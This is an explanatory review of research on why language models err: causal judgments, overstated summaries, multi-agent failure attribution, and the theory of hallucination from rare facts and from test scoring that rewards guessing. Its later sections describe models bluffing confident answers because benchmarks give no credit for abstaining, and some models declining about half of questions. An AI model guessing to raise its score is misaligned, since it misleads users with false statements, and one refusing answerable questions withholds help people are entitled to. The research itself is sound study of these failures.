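Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, undid much of this damage. It also made the models' answers more consistent with a single set of assumptions, especially when the prompt contained irrelevant text, and brought the models that had differed most from the students closer to the students' answers. It made little difference to some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered in nearly the same way under all eight combinations of conditions. The smaller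 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave stable answers only when it reasoned first.

The two studies measure different abilities, so their results do not conflict. In the contingency task, a model has to work out from raw records whether a causal link exists. In the task with two causes, the prompt states the links and the model has to reason from them. A model could easily reason well from stated links but be bad at judging from records whether a link exists.

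Both results might come from a single habit of accepting suggested causes without question. The prompts in the contingency task introduced each treatment as one that might cure the illness, so a model with this habit would overrate a useless drug. It would also reason neatly from the links in a story. Repeating the task without that suggestion would test this idea. The studies also used different models, and only the second let the models reason before answering, so Carro's scores don't reliably show how current models would do.

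### Overstated findings in summaries

Many users ask models to summarize research. If a study reports that screen time "is associated with" poor sleep, a summary may turn this into "screen time disrupts sleep". According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a careful answer would acknowledge that the evidence cannot establish a cause, name a specific obstacle (such as a third factor that affects both screen time and sleep), and propose a study that could settle the question.

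The largest study in this area measured a related error, generalizing more broadly than the source does. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. A summary can overgeneralize, for example, by leaving out a detail that limits whom a finding applies to. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, and most of the models did so even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Several models also summarized 100 full-length articles, most of them clinical, according to the preprint of the same title (2025).

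The models' summaries were also more likely than human ones to contain broad generalizations, with an odds ratio of 4.85. Because this ratio compares odds rather than percentages, the error was less than 4.85 times as common. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralized, 35% of the models' summaries would have done so. If 40% of human summaries did, the models' share would be 76%.

Dropping the limits of a finding and turning a correlation into a cause both overstate the evidence, and a model prone to one may well be prone to the other. But the figures from Peters and Chin-Yee do not show how often "associated with" became "causes".

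Measuring how often models strengthen causal claims would require a baseline, because scientists already use causal language often. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) found causal claims in 31.0% of 81,132 conclusions in article abstracts. The researchers classified the conclusions with software, counting wording such as "lead to" or "effective in" as causal and hedged wording such as "may increase" as correlational. A model that copied these conclusions faithfully would therefore make causal claims in almost a third of its summaries without having strengthened any of them.

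Causal and associational language are also hard to tell apart. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* looks for differences in causal wording between diabetes guidelines and the studies they cite. Even raters who specialized in causal inference often disagreed, more about how strongly a sentence implied a cause than about whether it implied one. Some of the original studies aimed to find a cause and used "associated" only because that is the custom in epidemiology, so stronger wording in a summary is not always a mistake.

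Part of the overstatement may come from which part of an article the model reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model rated an article's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The test used one model and a few journals from a single publisher, and it measured certainty, not causation. Still, a model with access only to the abstract may miss doubts that the authors express elsewhere in the article.

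### Which step made the agents fail

Developers increasingly build systems from several AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as a web browser. One agent might plan, another search and a third check the result. Developers have begun to ask language models to find where the error occurred when such a system gives a wrong final answer.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines the cause of a failure as the earliest decisive error. A step is a decisive error if the team failed but would have succeeded had that step been correct and the later steps adjusted accordingly. Suppose one agent looks up the population of the wrong city at step 3, another uses the figure in a calculation at step 5, and a third reports the result at step 8. The cause is step 3, although the mistake only becomes visible to the user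 at step 8.

Three experts applied this definition to 184 failures from 127 systems, creating a test called Who&When. Its logs have up to ten steps for automatically assembled teams and up to 130 for a team designed by hand. The work took the experts about 84 hours, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers before discussing them.

GPT-4o named the right agent in at most 53.5% of cases, when it read the whole log at once, and the right step in at most 14.2%, when it went through the log one step at a time. On the longest logs, step accuracy fell to nearly zero with every method. The reasoning models of the time were not reliably better. OpenAI's o1 found the step more often than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's R1 found it less often.

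Later models do much better on the same logs. The table shows how often each one named the right step.

| Source | Model | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, whole log at once | 12.5–13.5% | 3.5–5.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, one step at a time | 15.3–25.5% | 7.0–8.8% |
| *CatchBench* | GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | Not tested |
| *CatchBench* | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 45.2–50.0% | Not tested |
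| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The newer scores come from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, and from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Even the best current models miss the decisive step in about half of the short logs and in more than 60% of the long ones. The differences between these models' scores mean little. The scores for long logs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that Zheng's team tested only 28 of them. If so, a single log changes a model's score by 3.6 percentage points.

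The older scores may have been slightly less bad than they seemed. Zhang and colleagues put random guessing at 19.1% for the short logs, which would place GPT-4o below chance when it read the whole log. *CatchBench* puts random guessing at 11.9%. The short logs average nine steps, so a random guess should be right about one time in nine, which fits the *CatchBench* figure. GPT-4o therefore probably did about as well as chance.

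### Why some of those errors are not the model's fault

Some of the logs contain too little information because they include what each agent wrote but not what it was given to work from. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this makes a reliable answer impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They collected 220 new failures with complete records, including each agent's instructions and inputs. Their main method found the right step 17% of the time with only the outputs and 30% of the time with the complete record. Letting the method rerun parts of the task to test possible answers raised this to 33%.

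Missing information therefore matters a lot, but about 70% of the answers were still wrong when the model had all of it. Some of those answers may be defensible, since the experts who labeled the new failures agreed only moderately on which step was at fault before they discussed their differences. Researchers also define the cause differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Under Zhang's definition, the first agent caused the failure because it made the earliest error that mattered. Chen and colleagues blame the second because the team could still have recovered until the fact passed the check. Whether a model is marked correct for naming the first agent therefore depends on which definition the test uses.

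Researchers can avoid these disputes by causing the failure themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, researchers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the team then failed, so the cause is known. But an inserted error can leave traces that have nothing to do with the failure.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found such traces in runs from an agent that plays text-based games. The agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. A simple program that processed each step separately, and so could not compare steps, scored 100%.

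Models trained on these logs learned the shortcut. They scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added relevant reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points after the same change, but their scores were far lower to begin with. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the error in 56% to 59% of the original runs, so more than 40% of their answers were wrong even though the researchers knew the cause and the log contained visible signs of it.

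Some evidence suggests that models' internal activity contains more information about the failing step than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) on seven small open models to identify the failing step. On the short logs, the probe for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was right 47.6% of the time, while the model's answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar gap between internal signals of causal direction and a model's yes-or-no answers.

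The comparison favors the probe, however, because it learned from logs with the failing step marked and the model did not. Xu and Gao show that, for the inserted errors, a classifier can find the marked step without checking any cause. Zheng's team also improved the models' own answers by strengthening the connection between the parts that attend to the failing step and the parts that write the answer. This raised the same Qwen model's accuracy on the short logs to 30.2%. The gain is harder to explain as something only the probe had learned, although the researchers used marked logs to choose which parts to connect.

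### One news article and many price moves

When a model explains why a market moved, there is even less to check its answer against. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match news articles with price changes on Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet on future events. The price of a bet can serve as a rough estimate of the event's probability. The model, Qwen3.5-397B, received the question people were betting on, about two weeks of prices, the price change and one article. It scored how likely the article was to have caused the change.

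Some of the model's answers were plausible. When the estimated chance of a Japanese interest rate rise in December 2025 jumped from 69.0% to 84.4%, the model gave a score of 0.95 to an earlier article reporting that the Bank of Japan would consider a rise.

Others were not. The chance that the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026 fell from 32.0% to 22.5%, then recovered. The model scored an article reporting that Ethereum's price was flat at 0.75. It often named the same article as the cause of changes in other bets on Ethereum's price, whether they had risen or fallen.

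Good news for Ethereum should raise the odds that it reaches $6,000 and lower the odds that it falls below $1,000, so opposite moves do not by themselves prove a mistake. But news that the price had barely changed is a weak reason to move the odds sharply in either direction. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to a shared topic. This error is systematic because anyone who knows which article mentions Ethereum can predict what the model will name as the cause.

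The prompt included a specific warning against this. The model had to consider whether the article would push the price in the observed direction, whether the price would have moved anyway, and how the news could have affected traders. The instructions also included a reminder that most articles deserve a low score and that a shared topic is not enough for a high one. The model could give every article a score near zero, so it did not have to find a cause.

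No one knows how often models make this mistake, because there is no record of the true causes. But Qwen3.5-397B attributed 11.9% of the price changes to the news and the smaller Qwen3-32B attributed 47.8%, so at least one of these figures must be far from the truth.

The researchers also used the chosen articles to predict the direction of the price changes, and were right for 89.4% of the changes on Kalshi that the model had linked to at least one article. This is weak evidence that the articles caused the changes, because the model chose them after seeing which way the price moved and may have picked articles that merely fit that direction. When a second model chose the articles without seeing the outcome, accuracy fell to 84.5%. That is still high, but an article can help to predict a change without causing it, for example by reporting something that traders already knew.

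### Errors with the evidence in view

A model might name a false cause because it lacks the relevant facts or because it misuses the facts it has. These experiments help separate the two because their prompts supply the evidence.

| Error | Was the needed information in the prompt? |
|---|---|
| Crediting a useless treatment | Yes, the patient list was complete |
| Letting one independent cause affect the estimate of another | Yes, the story presented the causes as independent |
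| Generalizing beyond the source in a summary | Yes, if the model had the passage that limits the finding |
| Naming the wrong step in a failed task | Often, but not in at least 21% of the Who&When cases |
| Blaming a price change on an irrelevant article | Enough to reject the article, but not always to find the true cause |

Rare facts in the training text cannot be the main explanation for the errors in the first two rows. No training text could have contained the answer to whether Glimber cures Drizzlemorn disorder, and the models did not need that information to answer correctly. Other experiments provide evidence on whether models instead follow patterns in human writing. They examine how models infer causes from stated correlations and how models respond to the order in which a text mentions events.

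## The explanation from rare facts

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025 preprint; *Nature*, 2026) argue that pretraining would lead models to write falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their argument extends a theorem about models that write without a prompt, which Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024).

Any finite training text leaves out some true facts. If those facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model cannot distinguish them from false alternatives. But pretraining favors models that give some probability to unseen facts, because new text will contain them. Most of that probability goes to the false alternatives.

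### From writing statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by linking writing to the yes-or-no task of deciding whether a statement is valid. They divide all plausible statements into errors and valid statements, which include "I don't know", and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random.

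A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. It counts as answering "valid" if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as answering "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that the model misclassifies. The other two terms are corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The second, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and those statements' share of the source.

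Suppose, with invented figures, that a source states the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The training text happens to cover only 800 of the people. The model gives each of those 800 birthdays its correct probability of 1/1,000, and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people. Each of these gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model classifies them all as errors. It is wrong about the 200 true ones, which make up 20% of the valid half of the test and so 10% of the whole. As the 800 known birthdays have the right total probability, δ is zero:

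err ≥ 2 × 10% − 0.27% − 0 = 19.73%

The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.95%, slightly above the bound.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Errors make up half of the test and are weighted equally, so a false statement that the model classifies as valid accounts for only 1/(2|E|) of it. The model writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. A true statement that the model classifies as an error has a weight in the test equal to half its frequency in the source. A calibrated model must give the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the source. True statements can receive at most 1/|E| each, which is very little of that total, so nearly all of it goes to false ones.

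The result holds for any model that assigns probabilities to texts, whether it computes the probability of a passage token by token or all at once. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that these errors arise because models write one token at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters only where a model does badly on the classification test. Models seldom fail on spelling because it follows rules they can learn. No rule gives a person's birthday, so a model that has never seen it can do no better than chance. In the proof, Kalai and colleagues point out that training cannot depend on answers missing from the training text. One can therefore imagine someone picking those answers at random after training ends, and no model could reliably recognize answers picked after it was trained.

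The singleton rate estimates how many such facts there are. It is the number of questions that the training examples answer exactly once, divided by the number of examples. If 200 of 1,000 training examples each state a fact found in no other example, the singleton rate is 20%, and a calibrated pretrained model should give false answers to about 20% of questions from the same source.

This estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It gives the probability that the next observation will be new. If we remove each of the 1,000 examples in turn and look for its fact among the other 999, we fail to find it exactly 200 times. A new example from the same source should therefore contain an unseen fact about 20% of the time. The model's errors fall on these unseen facts. It could have memorized the 200 singletons, which only indicate how often unseen facts will come up.

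The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N allows for chance variation in the sample and is very large for small samples. The table assumes a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration.

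| Training examples | Allowance for sampling | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242 percentage points | None |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% |

With 1,000 examples, 20% is a reasonable estimate, but the theorem provides no guarantee. Real training sets are far larger. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the singleton rate, so for large training sets the bound is close to the best possible.

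### Why calibration forces the error

A model could avoid all these errors by repeating only what it has seen. In the birthday example, it would give each of the 800 known birthdays a probability of 1/800. But those birthdays would make up 100% of its output and only 80% of the source, so its miscalibration δ would be 0.2, enough to cancel the lower bound on its error rate. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would also make no errors but be badly calibrated.

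Pretraining works against both solutions. The penalty for a text is −log of its probability, so a model that gives an unseen true statement a probability of zero incurs an infinite penalty when that statement turns up. Kalai and colleagues show that smaller departures cost something too. Suppose one multiplies the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by a factor s, and then rescales everything so that the total is still 1. If L is the average penalty, then

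δ = |dL/ds| at s = 1

If δ is not zero, a slight change in s would lower the penalty, so the model has not reached the minimum. This reasoning applies to the average penalty over the whole source. A model trained many times on the same small text could still lower its penalty on that text by memorizing it.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem either. A calibrated model says "I don't know" as often as people do in that text, and that rate has little to do with what the model has failed to learn. If people answer a certain kind of question 90% of the time, the model will also answer 90% of the time, even when it has to guess.

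Some evidence suggests that pretrained models are calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained version of GPT-4 assigned to its answers closely matched how often those answers were right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning. But calibration is much easier when choosing among four given options than when writing a statement freely, so this result supports the theory only indirectly.

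*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats confident hallucination as one form of miscalibration, meaning that a model's confidence does not reflect whether it is correct. This is compatible with Kalai's explanation, although it sounds like the opposite claim. A model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is calibrated in Kalai's sense. If it then writes "born on 7 March" with no sign of doubt, the sentence conveys far more confidence than 1/365.

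### What the theory predicts for references

Kalai and Vempala think that references are not usually rare facts. People publish to be noticed, and even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's website and in several indexes. Few titles should therefore appear only once in the training data, and calibration alone should not force a model to invent them. The exception is work too new to have been mentioned elsewhere.

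The *Nature* article repeats this argument, acknowledges that false references are common anyway, and suggests that poor models may be the cause. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. For both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only the words "out of". It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Similarly, a neural network may store publication titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the network may lack capacity, since its weights must also hold many other kinds of information.

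This second cause makes the theory harder to test. Any false reference could come from a poor model, so the general bound fits all of them without predicting which ones will occur. Only the singleton bound makes a specific prediction, and it assumes that each missing answer is equally likely to be any of the candidates. *Innovation (2026)*, a later mathematical analysis, shows that the 2024 theorem needs a similar assumption. Without it, the theorem's bound rules nothing out once the training set is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

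A reference meets this assumption only in part, because some of its details are much easier to guess than others.

| Detail | Can a model guess it from the rest? | Likely error if the model has not memorized it |
|---|---|---|
| Page numbers, most of the identifier | Hardly | An arbitrary wrong value |
| Year | Roughly, from the topic | A plausible year |
| Journal or conference | Often, from the field | Another venue in the same field |
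| Authors | Partly, from the field | Other researchers in the field |
| Title | The style and topic, but rarely the exact words | A suitable title that no work has |

These details also differ in how often they appear in text. A blog post may mention a paper's title and first author but is unlikely to give its page numbers. The page numbers could therefore be singletons even if the title is not, and a model would then produce corrupted citations of fairly well-known works. The table also fits the reference in *Testing Our Foundations* that had the right title and venue but the wrong authors, all of whom are prominent in computing education.

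Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 to name five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics without searching, then checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were correct, 68 referred to real papers but got some details wrong, and 17 were fabricated. References to real papers tended to be more accurate when the paper was more highly cited (r = 0.75). The accuracy of titles and first authors rose steadily with the number of citations. Co-authors and journals were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even above that.

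This is roughly what the theory predicts, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Niimi also split the references at the median citation count and scored them from 0 (fabricated) to 2 (correct). The highly cited half averaged 1.245 and the other half 0.725. But a fabricated work has no citations, so all 17 fabricated references presumably fell into the lower half with a score of zero. Without them, the lower half would average about 1.09, much closer to the upper half's average.

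The results for publication years are also hard to interpret. The accuracy of the years was unrelated to citation count (r = 0.038), and Niimi proposes that the model infers a likely year from when research on the topic was most active. The errors may have a simpler explanation, because Niimi's prompt requested "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. In all four errors that Niimi prints beside the correct records, GPT-4.1 gave the year as 2023, although the papers date from 2020 to 2022.

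Some of the errors are unrelated to rarity. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year and venue for a paper with more than 12,000 citations, whose correct details must appear in thousands of reference lists. Another reference seems to combine two highly cited articles by the same lead author with the wording of a survey title. Niimi attributes this to interference between similar memories. Such errors fit the poor-model explanation better than the singleton bound.

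The theory predicts more errors for obscure works, which agrees with the higher fabrication rates for lesser-known disorders. It also suggests why a pretrained model would try to cite obscure works even when a user would accept any relevant paper. People cite both obscure and famous works, and a calibrated model reproduces that mixture, including works whose details it has not learned.

The singleton rate doesn't account for very recent works. It estimates what is missing from a sample of a particular source, and a training text collected in 2024 is not a sample of the literature of 2026. Counting its singletons doesn't show how many papers will appear later, so the error rate for these papers could be far higher than the bound. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of mismatch between training text and questions as a separate cause of error.

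### Experiments that vary the share of rare facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling the training text. They began with very simple models that choose each item in a record based on the item before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often the records repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

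The bound allows an error rate below the singleton rate if the model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. The experiment therefore supports the predicted relationship, but using the singleton rate to forecast the error rate would have overestimated it by a factor of about two. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied across models and data, and they also treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect.

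They next trained four small language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. Models trained on data with fewer singletons again made fewer false statements. To change calibration separately, they repeated some training examples, which made the models overconfident about them. In one test with the smaller T5 model, the singleton rate was about 28%. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the rate of false statements by about 40%, with little effect on the accuracy of answers to direct questions. This is good evidence for the surprising part of the theory, that making a model less calibrated can lead it to make fewer false statements.

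The results for GPT-2 were less favorable. Repeating examples at the end of training increased false statements, and repeating them at the start reduced false statements by only 8% to 10%. Like most chatbots, GPT-2 predicts text from left to right, so its results are probably the better guide to how chatbots behave.

The experiments leave another explanation open. The training set always had 10,000 examples, so a lower singleton rate meant fewer different facts and more repetitions of each. The models may have made fewer errors because they learned each fact better, even if the amount of missing information made no difference. Kalai and Vempala, who reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, would presumably accept both explanations, since their theory attributes errors to poor models as well as missing facts.

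### Whether false statements are inevitable

The singleton bound applies to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the stronger claim that every language model must hallucinate, however developers train it.

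Their proof uses a method called diagonalization. They list all the models and all the possible questions, and then define the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answer of the model with the same number. With three models and two possible answers, it might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
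| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Correct answer, by definition | No | Yes | No |

In the proof, every model is wrong about at least one question, and a variation makes each model wrong about infinitely many. But the proof defines the correct answers so that each model gets some wrong, whereas a real fact, such as the title of a dissertation, does not depend on what any model answers. The theorem therefore shows that no model could be right in every conceivable world, but not how often a model must be wrong about the real one.

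The proof also counts any output other than the single correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know" unless that is the correct answer. If hallucination means a plausible falsehood, a model can avoid it by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and writes "I don't know" in response to anything else.

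Abstaining does make a system less useful, and Imamura (2026) describes this trade-off mathematically in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*. A system that always abstains makes no errors but is useless, so the paper considers how many questions a system can answer without risking an error. In some fields, no computer program can correctly answer every question that has a definite answer. For example, no program can answer "yes" for every statement that a sufficiently powerful mathematical theory proves and "no" for every statement that it refutes. Imamura stresses that this is a worst case and gives no estimate of error rates in practice. The result also has little bearing on references, because anyone can check a title against a finite catalogue.

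Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that hallucination is inevitable, and treat a refusal to answer as a sign of incompleteness. They also argue, more relevantly to references, that a model of finite size cannot store an unlimited number of facts that follow no pattern, such as arbitrary dates and numbers. The number of publications is finite, so the theorem does not settle whether a model can store all their page numbers in practice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that some errors are unavoidable but argues that they can become too rare to matter. It compares language models to computers, which are useful even though they cannot compute most mathematical functions.

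Abstention also helps only if a model abstains at the right times. *Incentives or Ontology? (2025)* argues that language models cannot do this, because rare and missing information both produce weak signals inside them. On this view, "I don't know" is a learned phrase like any other, and a model writes it when the context resembles earlier uses of it.

Tests of abstention give some reason to doubt this. In *KGHaluBench (2026)*, a benchmark of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. But Llama gave false descriptions of only 30.0%, compared with Gemma's 58.7%, because it abstained far more often. If Llama had abstained at random, it would have withheld many correct descriptions too, and would have needed considerably more knowledge than Gemma to match its score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning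 (2025)* reports that training can improve a model's ability to judge when to abstain, and that a model with 4 billion parameters can match the confidence calibration of much larger ones. But models can also abstain too much. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half of the questions in KGHaluBench.

### Causal claims about data in the prompt

The singleton bound concerns facts that are missing from the training text, so it cannot explain errors about evidence in the prompt, such as concluding that a useless treatment works. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a system must make errors about a text it is given to summarize or translate, since it could compare its output with the text and discard the mistakes. They also note that OpenAI reported more success in reducing these errors than errors about outside facts.

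The more general link between writing and classifying still applies, so a model that cannot distinguish justified causal claims from unjustified ones will write some of each, just as a poor model miscounts letters. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes the word as a few tokens instead of separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Assuming that both had similar training text, Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 was the poorer model for this task. Some causal errors may also come from a poor model, which would fit the finding by Dettki and colleagues that step-by-step reasoning undid much of the damage from irrelevant text.

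But the bound takes the rate of misclassification as given, so it does not explain why a model would misjudge causal evidence or attribute a price change to an article merely because the two share a topic.

Rare facts matter more when a user asks what caused an obscure event and supplies no evidence. If only one local newspaper reported why a bridge closed in 1987, a model has as little training text to learn from as it does for a little-known person's birthday. Other questions, such as whether coffee lengthens life, are discussed at length in the training text, so a false answer to one of them is more likely to reflect what people have written than a gap in the text.

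## The explanation from rewards for guessing

Gaps left by pretraining don't explain why a model guesses, since post-training could in principle teach it to write "I don't know" instead. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that false statements survive post-training because the tests developers use to judge models give no credit for abstaining. They compare models to students, who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones. A student unsure of a date may earn a mark by writing "30 September", but not by leaving a blank. People learn outside school that bluffing can embarrass them, but on this account a model is always in the position of a student taking an exam.

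### Why guessing pays

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday and assigns equal probability to all 365 dates. Naming any date earns 1/365 of a point on average, and abstaining earns nothing.

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of scoring. Even when the model is uncertain which answer earns the point, it assigns a probability of 1 to at least one of them earning it. Its probabilities for the individual answers must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero and a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof also applies to a model that can search, whenever the search fails to settle the question.

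The explanation assumes that abstaining never counts as correct, but on some tests it does. One test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

Right-or-wrong scoring can rank a model that guesses above one that abstains. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the other 400, while the second guesses and is right 10% of the time. The second model scores 640 points to the first model's 600, although it has made 360 false statements and the first has made none.

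### What a penalty changes

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points, while a correct one still earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if

p > L/(1 + L)

| Penalty for an error (L) | Answering pays above | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
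| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

(The preprint misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of 67%.) Instead of deducting points, a test can create the same incentives by giving partial credit of L/(1 + L) for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and an error earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

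American college entrance exams once penalized wrong answers, and some Indian entrance exams have too. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should also state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, models can't adjust to it, so a low penalty will favor models that guess more and a high one will favor models that abstain more. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't specify by how much, so they don't determine how large the penalty should be.

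A penalty also works only if the grader notices the errors. Suppose that an error costs 3 points but the grader mistakes half of all false answers for correct ones. The expected score of an answer becomes

p + (1 − p)(0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3) = 2p − 1

Guessing now raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%, instead of 75%. References are especially vulnerable to this, since a grader who doesn't look up each one can judge it only by its appearance.

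### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests used by four well-known leaderboards in June 2025. The tests included multiple-choice science questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. Nine of the ten scored each answer, or each part of it, as either right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer that looks useful but contains false statements.

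One of the other nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. But a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence in every answer would score perfectly on that measure.

The ten tests are a small sample, chosen for their influence, and none is specifically about references. Scoring has also begun to change. The 2026 article cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error.

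OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much ranking models by accuracy can hide. In the company's blog post, Kalai and colleagues compare o4-mini with the newer GPT-5-mini, using figures that OpenAI published when it released GPT-5. For the 2026 article, they ran both models again, first with the question alone and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

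| Run | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's earlier figures | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI's earlier figures | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| New run, question alone | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| New run, question alone | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| New run, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| New run, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

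In both comparisons where the models could abstain freely, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made about three times as many errors. Deducting a tenth of a point for each error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score in the other runs came from caution rather than from knowing less.

GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When instructed to guess, it attempted about another 62% of the test, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. Roughly 9% of the extra answers were therefore right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction.

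The same restraint may also explain GPT-5-mini's low rate of false references in the audit of ten commercial models, though nobody has shown this.

### An experiment with a stated penalty

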